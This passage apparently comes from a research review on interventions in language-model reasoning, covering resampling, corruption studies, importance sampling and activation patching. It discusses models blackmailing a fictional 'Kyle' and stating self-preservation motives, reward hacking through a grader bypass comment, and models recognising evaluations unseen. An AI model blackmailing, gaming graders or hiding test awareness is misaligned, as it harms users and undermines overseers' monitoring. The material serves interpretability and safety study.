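In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects to error correction. They argue that the inserted text is unlike what the model would have written, so the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant" and overwrites it.

There is good evidence that models recover from edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered nine reasoning models' own correct traces at five points and sampled eight continuations from each altered trace. The edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph and a correct step from another model. Most models still reached the right answer in a majority of continuations for nearly every problem.

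Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. About 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed reasoning. The share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, when the edit was a paragraph about slavery and the Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. Adding "Wait" after an edit improved recovery. The largest average gain, 20.5 percentage points, came when the edit inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of thought a tenth of the way through a logic problem.

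These results fit the error-correction account, but they don't show that the models recognised the text as foreign. A correct step from another model raised doubt much less than noise or mistakes did, so the models may have been reacting mainly to what was wrong with the text. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never mention tampering unless asked. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models could solve. A model can recover from a bad step in such a problem by working out the answer again, but a decision about blackmail has no correct answer to return to.

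When another model paraphrased the whole trace up to the chosen point, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, although a manual check of 100 paraphrases found that they preserved the meaning. The paraphrases removed most of the hedging, leaving 6.8 per cent of sentences expressing doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6 per cent of their sentences. Paraphrasing early in the trace also shortened the traces of four out of five models by about 60 per cent. Off-policy text can therefore change the outcome by either suppressing or triggering error correction.

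Resampled sentences may also have more effect because they differ in meaning from the inserted ones. The inserted doubts were mostly generic, such as "But I'm not sure". In one published example, the model had just speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative". Both sentences pass a filter for doubt, but the resampled one rejects a particular idea because the model wrote it for that context.

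This explanation is hard to dismiss because a sentence's effect can depend only on its words and their context, not on who wrote them. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence more probable did not make it equivalent to a resampled one. A better test would keep the specific objection fixed and vary only how naturally the sentence expresses it.

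The handwritten and resampled sentences could also come at different positions in the reasoning, because a researcher can insert a doubtful sentence anywhere, while resampling produces one only where the model is likely enough to generate it. If the model's decision was already uncertain at those positions, it may have been easier to change there. Comparing the two kinds of sentence only at positions where both are available would remove this difference.

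### Edits that override the model's reasoning

Some off-policy edits have large effects, particularly when they supply the result that the model is about to use. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a problem and a worked solution after changing one or more digits of the solution's results. In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the correct final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the total as 159,973,389,714,262. The 389 should be 388, and the 9 is the altered digit from the supplied solution.

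When one digit was altered, the researchers scored a response 1 if it copied the digit and 0.5 if it resisted. On six word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini averaged 0.50. Telling R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong reduced its score only to 0.83. Prefilling R1's answer with a similar statement reduced the score to 0.50 but also made R1 less reliable on multiplication.

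The test is small, and it differs from editing a model's reasoning in place. Cui and colleagues put the altered solution in the prompt with the words "Below is your previous thought", and used R1's reasoning for every model they tested. The models may have relied on the solution because it came with the user's question. They also generally resisted it more when the researchers changed more digits, which suggests that a single wrong digit misleads the models partly because it is hard to detect.

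A robot experiment gives stronger evidence that altered reasoning can control what a model does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used DeepThinkVLA, a model that takes a camera image and an instruction, writes a short chain of thought and then produces ten movements, repeating this cycle throughout a task. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition covered ten simulated tabletop tasks and 600 attempts.

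| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Replacing only the reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the success lost to the wrong instruction, and all ten tasks improved. Every task used the same scene, so once the instruction was wrong, the original goal appeared only in the inserted reasoning. The robot's actions must therefore have depended on the content of the reasoning.

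The inserted reasoning didn't restore normal performance, however. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the undisturbed level, but it was 38.0 points below. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the actions directly, and its conflict with the inserted reasoning may have caused additional errors.

The insertion software also duplicated the markers around the reasoning. In one check, inserting the model's own reasoning unchanged altered the first action by up to 0.024, compared with a largest movement component of 0.092. The researchers did not measure how this affected success over whole attempts. A control that reinserted the model's own reasoning at every step would measure this, and should reproduce the 97.3 per cent if the procedure is harmless.

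The robot had less opportunity to recover from an edit than the models in the blackmail scenario. It produced its movements directly after the edited text, without further reasoning, and the researchers edited the text again in every cycle. Similarly, the wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues inserted usually changed the answer the model was forced to give, but rarely the one it eventually reached. The same edit to the same model can therefore have a large effect in one experimental design and a small effect in another.

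### Corruption studies and the final answer line

Researchers also edit finished chains of thought to find out which steps matter. In a *corruption study*, they introduce errors into one part of the chain, ask the model for an answer and measure how much accuracy falls. Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that researchers using this design can mistake where the answer appears for where the model does its reasoning.

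Worked solutions in common mathematics benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which can make the last steps of the reasoning seem more important than they are. Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B solutions to grade-school problems with the last third of each corrupted. Accuracy fell from 97 to 21 per cent, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent.

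Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered much more than the reasoning, but the reasoning still raised accuracy from 2 to 40 per cent when the answer line was wrong. The answer's position also mattered in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the model followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but 2 per cent when it appeared in a header before the question.

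A model that copies the final line of a finished solution may still need the intermediate steps when it writes its own. Garcia tested this by having Qwen2.5-3B solve 200 problems and forcing it to answer after each step. Accuracy was 2 per cent after the first step, 14 per cent after the second and 27 per cent after the third, compared with 56 per cent after the full solution. Evidently, the model could not have given most of its correct answers at the start. Forced answers have the weaknesses described earlier, but if the model had already settled on the correct answers, it should have been able to give more of them in the early steps.

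The task changed between the two parts of the study, from solving a problem to reading off the result of a finished solution. Whether the model wrote the solution itself does not explain the contrast. When Garcia took solutions that Qwen2.5-3B had written and changed only the final answer, the model followed the wrong answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for solutions from the benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant.

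The effect weakens in larger models. Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48 per cent of the time, Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, 30 per cent, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 per cent. Corruption studies remain distorted even after the tendency to copy the wrong answer fades. In Qwen2.5-14B, corrupting the last third still lowered accuracy by 17 points with the answer line present and by 2 points without it. At 32B, accuracy without the answer line was 100 per cent and hardly changed no matter where Garcia introduced errors.

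Garcia also presents the experiment on the 3B model as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' corruption method. The rerun shows that the method can give a wrong result when a chain states its answer. It does not overturn the original results, which came from multiple-choice tests and a much larger model. Garcia recommends checking how well the model does without reasoning, recording where the chain states the answer, and corrupting each part of the chain separately.

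### How resampling measures importance

Resampling can measure a sentence's influence using replacements that the model writes itself. *Thought Anchors*, by the same research group, introduced the method and applied it to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard mathematics problems. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. For a given sentence S, they sampled 100 rollouts that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence T and continued from there.

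They compared the two sets of outcomes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For distributions P and Q over outcomes a, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P is the distribution after resampling and Q is the one with the original sentence, S. If the resampled sentence, T, means the same as S, we learn little about S by comparing P and Q, so the researchers count only rollouts in which T and S differ in meaning. They call the result *counterfactual importance*.

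When S is removed, the model often writes its content again later. Macar and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, which counts only rollouts in which the content of S never returns. In the following invented example, 80 per cent of rollouts end in blackmail when S is present.

| Rollouts included | Number | Ending in blackmail | Importance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
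| All resampled rollouts | 100 | 68% | 0.04 |
| The replacement has a different meaning | 40 | 50% | 0.22 |
| The content also never returns | 15 | 13% | 1.03 |

*Resilience* measures how persistently the content returns. Suppose sentence 12 is "The affair gives me leverage over Kyle". The researchers resample from there, and the model first writes something else but returns to the idea in sentence 17. They resample from sentence 17, and the idea returns in sentence 23. They resample from sentence 23, and no similar sentence appears. The idea returned after two rounds of resampling, so its resilience is 2.

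These procedures treat two sentences as similar if their embeddings are closer than the median distance. If that median is taken over all pairs of sentences in the data, half of all pairs count as similar, and a long continuation will nearly always contain a match. Resilience is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of sentence within one study than as an absolute number.

Resampling and forced answers identify different sentences as important. In *Thought Anchors*, calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty had the largest effect on resampled outcomes. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three. If the model then decided to check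 by converting the number to decimal, a forced answer at that point might still be 20. But the decision would have made the model more likely to reach 19 eventually, and resampling would detect that.

*Thought Anchors* also tested intervening directly on the network by preventing later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. This could put the model in an unnatural state, so the researchers compared the results with resampling. The two measures agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures one sentence's direct effect on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through sentences in between.

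### Self-preservation in the blackmail traces

Models in the blackmail scenario often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation look like their motive. Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had counterfactual++ importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all rollouts ended in blackmail, this would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Plans to blackmail Kyle had higher importance. The self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, with resilience of roughly 1 to 4 rounds, and inserting more of them had almost no effect.

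The low score is more convincing because the labelling model had instructions to include plans that stressed survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised the category's importance if such plans mattered. However, the score is lower than the variation of about 0.01 that chance would typically produce with 100 rollouts in each group and two equally likely outcomes. This may be because many of these sentences appeared when nearly every rollout was already heading for the same outcome, so they would have had little importance whatever they said.

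Plans have higher importance partly because the measure is stricter. A model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to send a threat, so excluding such plans also excludes much of the blackmail. A model can, however, easily threaten Kyle without mentioning survival. The measure therefore shows that blackmail depends more on a plan than on a stated motive, but it can't show which sentence first led the model towards blackmail.

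Removing a declaration of self-preservation also does not remove any underlying motive. The emails still contain the threat of deletion, and the model's activations could represent that threat even if the model does not write about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the result as suggestive. The result is good evidence that the written declarations do not drive the blackmail. Testing whether a representation of the threat drives it would require intervening on the activations, as in Harding's account of when a system uses information.

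### Reasoning moved to a different prompt

A chain of thought can also carry an influence that it never mentions. To study this, Macar and colleagues used their multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint. For each question, they chose a trace in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the start of the trace to the hint-free prompt, as described earlier, and repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace. This method is known as *transplant resampling*.

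The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Since the new run contained neither the hint nor the activations it had produced, any influence the hint still had must have come through the text. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues describe the result as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, and contrast it with reasoning invented to justify an answer the model has already chosen.

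The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. Transplanting more of any trace tends to make its final answer more likely, whether or not a hint was involved. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a follow-up by the blogger intentionallydense, provides a control by transplanting both the hinted traces and correct traces written without a hint into two smaller models. The table shows how often each model chose the transplanted trace's answer.

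| Model and transplanted trace | No reasoning transplanted | Full trace transplanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hinted | 29.6% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, correct | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hinted | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct | 36.4% | 84.1% |

Both models followed correct reasoning about as readily as hinted reasoning, so the rise doesn't show that text written under a hint has a special effect on the model. A closer control would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves looked the same, the shape of the curve would not be evidence about how the hint works. The original evidence that the hint influences the answer would be unaffected, because it comes from comparing runs with and without the hint.

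The end of the curve is harder to interpret because the text late in a trace often states or strongly implies its answer, and Garcia found that small models tend to adopt a stated answer. Transplants from the middle of a trace, before it reaches a conclusion, are better evidence that a bias has accumulated in the reasoning itself.

intentionallydense also found that the published file of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions. When Qwen3-1.7B resisted the transplanted reasoning, its usual answers explained why. On seven questions it almost never chose the hinted answer by itself, and it followed the hinted reasoning only about 15 per cent of the time. On six others it rarely chose the correct answer by itself, and it followed the correct reasoning only about 23 per cent of the time. Resistance to a transplant is therefore no sign that the model has detected a bias, and it may occur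 simply because the text disagrees with the answer the model would otherwise give.

### What resampling can miss

Resampling keeps the model close to its own policy, which makes it hard to test thoughts the model seldom has. If a model would express an ethical objection only once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 samples will probably miss it. Researchers can draw more samples or accept a sentence that only roughly matches the objection, but that sentence may have a different effect. A handwritten sentence is available immediately, and it is also the right test if the concern is that an attacker or a faulty tool could insert one.

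The stricter importance measure can also underestimate thoughts that the model can hardly avoid. If a thought keeps returning until the procedure reaches its limit on the number of rounds, the researchers have no rollout without it, and the trace drops out of the measure. The thought may matter most in these dropped traces. The measured importance can then be low because the remaining traces are the ones in which the model could easily do without the thought. Reporting the number of dropped traces alongside importance and resilience would show how serious the problem is.

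Compute also limits the method. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 rollouts at each sentence of a single trace takes around 30 million tokens, since each rollout has to write about half of the trace on average.

A study of job applications by Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less compute. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. This let them estimate the average effect of a type of sentence, but not of any individual sentence. For one résumé, sentences stating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points. For another, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual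 lowered it by 5.9 points.

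## Weighting forced text by how likely the model was to write it

If a behaviour occurs only once in thousands of runs, resampling will rarely produce it. Researchers can produce it at will by inserting text, but this doesn't show how often it would occur naturally. *Importance sampling*, a long-established statistical technique, addresses both problems. Researchers insert text that tends to cause the behaviour, then weight each result by how likely the model was to write that text itself.

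Such rare behaviour can matter a lot once many people use a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of requests got at least one harmful answer.

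### From an inserted prefix to an ordinary rate

Let p(y) be the probability that the model starts its output with the prefix y, and r(y) the share of continuations from y that show the behaviour. The ordinary rate R is a sum over all prefixes of a given length:

R = Σ p(y) × r(y)

Suppose one prefix leads to cheating 80 per cent of the time, but the model writes it only once in 1,000 runs. The prefix contributes 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 to the ordinary rate of cheating.

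There are far too many prefixes to list, so the researcher draws them from a *proposal distribution* q, such as a second model that cheats more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × r(y)

The researcher can estimate R by averaging over runs whose prefixes are drawn from q. A run that ends in cheating counts as p(y)/q(y), its *importance weight*, and any other run counts as zero. If q gives the example prefix a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 runs, about 50 start with the prefix and 40 of those end in cheating. If the other 50 runs contain no cheating, the estimate is 40 × 0.002/100 = 0.0008. Ordinary sampling would need 1,250 runs on average to find one case of cheating.

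The model can compute p(y) in one pass over the prefix by multiplying the token probabilities. The calculation also needs q(y), which is unknown for a sentence that a person wrote. Such a sentence still gives a lower bound of p(y) × r(y) on the ordinary rate, because other prefixes can only add to that rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on small language models by estimating how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token. It did better than extrapolating from the model's usual outputs, but it fails if nobody can find an example of the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate by treating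 the hash as random.

### Missed routes and dominant weights

The estimate is correct on average only if the proposal gives some probability to every route by which the model reaches the behaviour. Suppose the model in the example also has a second way to cheat. Once in 50 runs it writes an innocent-looking prefix that leads to cheating 10 per cent of the time. This adds 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the ordinary rate, bringing the true rate to 0.0028. A proposal that never produces the second prefix still gives an estimate of 0.0008, which is too low by a factor of 3.5.

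Giving the second prefix a tiny probability satisfies the formal condition but hardly helps in practice. If the prefix is sampled from the proposal once in 10,000 runs, its weight is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. With 100 runs per experiment, only about one experiment in 1,000 will include cheating that starts with this prefix. The estimated rate in that experiment will be about 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the estimate in nearly all the others will be about 0.0008. The average over all experiments is correct, but a researcher who runs one experiment will almost certainly get an underestimate.

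Long prefixes make extreme weights more likely because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.2 at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 9,100 over 50 tokens. A common check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If one run has a weight of 1 and 99 others have weights of 0.001, the 100 runs count as about 1.2 equally weighted runs.

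This check can only detect problems in the runs the researcher has. In the example, the 40 cheating runs all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 40, the maximum, even though the estimate misses most of the cheating. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about unobserved routes, and also warns that a proposal which reaches the behaviour through text the model would be unlikely to write may undersample the routes the model usually takes. A good proposal should therefore make all the model's own routes more common by about the same factor.

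### Proposals built from the model itself

A slightly altered version of the model can serve as a proposal that stays close to the original. Angell and colleagues steered each model towards harmful answers, let the steered version write the first tokens, and had the original write the rest. The original model's probabilities for the later tokens appear in both p and q and cancel, so only the opening needs a weight. This amounts to a weighted prefill with a random opening. They also mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the steered model's so that every possible opening could still appear.

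The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events by training a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in the output of GPT-2 Small, because the researchers needed to compute the true probabilities precisely.

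In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) avoided importance weights. They blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer refuses requests, measured how often different blends complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling to distinguish requests the original model sometimes complied with from those it never did. It also beat importance sampling, but their version sampled whole answers from the altered model, without the switching and mixing that Angell and colleagues used.

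Extrapolation can also miss some of the ways a model produces a behavior. In a reader's example, a model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered version is much more likely to say "numbskull" than "buffoon". The extrapolated rate of insults is one in a million, but the true rate is 11 times higher.

A different solution is to sample only from the original model, which keeps all the text on-policy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift sampling towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to reach the rare event, judging by the model's internal representations. How much sampling this saves depends on whether those representations give an early sign of the event.

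### Early signs of reward hacking

*Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (EleutherAI, 2026) applied importance sampling directly to prefilled reasoning. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The paper tested whether weighted prefills could detect that a model was learning to reward hack before it did so often enough for people to notice.

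The test used programming problems with flawed graders. For example, one grader skipped all its tests if the submitted code contained the comment "BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK". Each problem came with a hint about the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on solutions that exploited 14 kinds of flaw, saved copies of the model (checkpoints) during training, and tested these checkpoints on other kinds of flaw.

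For the proposal, they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B, called the donor, on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. The donor wrote its own reasoning before each solution. Because training had not directly changed how the donor reasoned, they hoped its reasoning would be natural for the original model while still leading to exploits. They compared this reasoning with reasoning from a Qwen donor and from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives results for the first checkpoint. Surprisal is summed over the whole prefix and given in nats, assuming natural logarithms.

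| Source of the prefix | Surprisal, 5 words | Exploits, 5 words | Surprisal, 100 words | Exploits, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS donor | 15.8 | 4.1% | 145.9 | 18.6% |
| Qwen donor | 44.5 | 3.8% | 264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude | 28.8 | 0.5% | 327.9 | 0.9% |

The GPT-OSS donor's prefixes were both the most natural and the most effective. Qwen's prefixes may have had high surprisal partly because many of them started mid-reasoning, which is an unusual way for a response to open. Qwen often mentioned the exploit only halfway through its reasoning, so the researchers cut everything before that point.

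Even with the best prefixes, the estimates for early checkpoints were far below the true rate, which the researchers measured by sampling up to 64 times per problem without prefills.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
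| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The errors here come from the two published rates. For checkpoints 6 and 25, the ratios in the post imply errors ten times larger. The early estimates each rested on only one to ten successful exploits, with very uneven weights. The last three estimates exceed 1, which is another sign of unstable weights.

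The estimates seem to be too low mainly because the prefixes made the model think about exploiting the grader from the start, whereas early in training most exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned the idea. A search for words such as "cheat" and "bypass" found none in 62.5 per cent of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7 per cent of the 192 at checkpoint 44. A keyword search can miss a plan phrased in other words, but the change is large. The early estimates are therefore closer to the rate of deliberate cheating than to the rate of all cheating.

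This may also explain why Angell and colleagues had more success. A model usually complies with a harmful request or refuses it in its first few words, so a short opening covers most of the ways it could reach a harmful answer. But a model can happen upon an exploit at any point in a long solution.

The estimates were too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints helped predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 per cent. With the GPT-OSS donor, the slope of the estimates reached an AUROC of 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one. At the same cutoffs, the Qwen donor scored 0.63 and 0.82, and the Claude prefixes scored 0.27 and 0.52. Scoring the probability of example exploits without any reasoning did no better than chance.

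The perfect score comes from only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models trained on unrelated data. A method that recognised the exploit-trained model but could not distinguish between its kinds of exploit would score 0.90. The 1.00 therefore shows only that the method also ranked the other two negative cases correctly, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, where reward hacking normally arises.

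The trend also partly reflects a change in how the model cheats. Between checkpoints 1 and 44, the measured rate rose about 230-fold, while the estimate rose 4-million-fold. As the model learned to exploit graders deliberately, its reasoning became more like the donor's, which raised the weights as well as the rate. A rising estimate can still be a useful warning, but a low one doesn't show that a model rarely cheats.

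### Scoring a sentence without continuing from it

A prefill experiment can measure how probable the inserted text was and what the model does after reading it. *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) used only the probability, with the aim of detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested, even if it doesn't write this down.

The method, called a *logit monitor*, takes reasoning that the model wrote itself. At the end of each sentence, it appends "The user might be testing", multiplies the probabilities the model gives to those tokens, and then discards the appended words. If the probabilities of the five words were 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, the score would be 0.000012, treating each word as one token. Sampling would need about 83,000 continuations to find one that started this way, but the monitor needs only one pass over the text.

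Aranguri compared the monitor with a judge model that read complete rollouts and counted how many expressed suspicion of a test. The main experiment used Kimi K2.5 and measured how well each method distinguished prompts in Fortress, a safety benchmark, from real user prompts in WildChat. With one rollout per prompt, the logit monitor reached an AUROC of 0.79, while the judge levelled off at 0.75 even with 100 rollouts. The monitor also did better with one rollout than the judge did with ten at predicting which Fortress prompts would produce at least one suspicious rollout in 100. It needed about a hundredth as many rollouts as the judge to distinguish Fortress from WildChat prompts for Qwen 3 32B, and to distinguish WildChat prompts from tests generated with Petri for Kimi. However, only the Petri prompts had system prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the WildChat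 prompts.

The monitor worked almost as well before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.74 on the first task and 0.77 on the second. On Fortress, whether a rollout expressed suspicion explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in its score, while whether its prompt ever produced a suspicious rollout explained 24.9 per cent. The tendency to suspect a test thus seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and a rollout that expresses no suspicion may differ from one that does mainly by chance.

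Discarding the words avoids several problems with prefills. The model never has to continue from text it would not have written, so it can't correct, ignore or go along with that text. The inserted words also don't disturb the state being studied, because they can't affect activations at earlier positions. The score is exactly the chance that the model would write the phrase at that point, if the sampling settings don't exclude unlikely tokens or change their probabilities.

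The result still depends on the wording. Only 13.3 per cent of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began with "The user might be testing", and 0.2 per cent with "This is clearly a test". The monitor can rank prompts correctly if the chosen phrase makes up a similar share of suspicious sentences across prompts. If some prompts make the model write "This looks like a benchmark" instead, the monitor will underestimate suspicion there, just as importance sampling underestimates a probability when the proposal misses one of the ways an event can happen. The best phrase also varied with the setting. At the start of the reasoning, "This is clearly a test" reached an AUROC of 0.83 on both tasks.

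A high score may not reflect suspicion of an evaluation. The monitored words could be followed by "my limits" or "a web form", and Fortress prompts differ from WildChat prompts in subject as well as in being tests. The second task is more convincing because all its prompts come from Fortress. Harmful requests from real users would be a better control for the first task.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a model might recognise a test but have learned not to write about it. A probe on the activations might then still detect recognition that the monitor would mostly miss. Aranguri also tried comparing the phrase with one meaning "I am in deployment", but had no success after a few hours, partly because models rarely express that thought clearly enough to provide a natural wording for it.

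## Patched activations that ordinary inputs never produce

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers can measure how far a prefill departs from what the model would have written. It assigns no probability to its activations, so researchers who overwrite some of them can observe the effect but need another way to judge whether the network could have reached that state by itself. Much of interpretability research depends on this judgement, because replacing activations is its main way of testing what a model represents.

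### Three ways of replacing activations

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another run of the same model. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one component's activation from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component appears to matter for recalling where landmarks are. The component may be an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens; an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token separately; or the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

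In *mean-difference patching*, the researcher averages the activations for each of two classes of input, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. They subtract one average from the other and add the difference to an activation. (Steering adds a vector in a similar way while the model writes an answer.)

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, is for variables that a network spreads over many neurons. The researcher trains a change of coordinates A, typically a rotation, so that a few of the new coordinates hold the variable and the others hold everything else. Let h_trg be the activation to be altered, h_src the activation from the other run, I the identity matrix, and D a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The patched activation ĥ is then

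ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A(h_trg) + D A(h_src)]

The researcher rotates both activations with a matrix A, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts A, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the patched model gives the answers that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new cases in which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

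For example, a researcher may suspect that one coordinate records whether a subject is plural. Patching it from "The keys near the cabinet" into "The key near the cabinet" should change the next word from "is" to "are". If this works for many sentences, researchers usually conclude that the coordinate records whether the subject is plural and that the model uses it to choose the verb. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because patching changes the model's behaviour rather than just predicting it. But the conclusion is about ordinary runs, so the evidence supports it only if the patched state works the way an ordinary state does.

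### Natural parts in unnatural combinations

Grant and colleagues proved that a patch can produce an unnatural activation even when each of its coordinates comes from a natural activation. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One natural activation is on the right-hand edge, at c + (r, 0), and another is on the top edge, at c + (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from the right-hand point and the second from the top point gives c + (r, r). This point is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it is outside the disc.

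The same problem arises for almost any shape. Coordinate patches are guaranteed to stay within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. So if the value of one coordinate limits the natural values of another, some patch will produce a combination that never occurs naturally. The proof shows that such patches exist, but not how often an experiment produces them or whether they matter.

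Grant and colleagues measured how far altered activations diverge from natural ones under mean-difference patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They note that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

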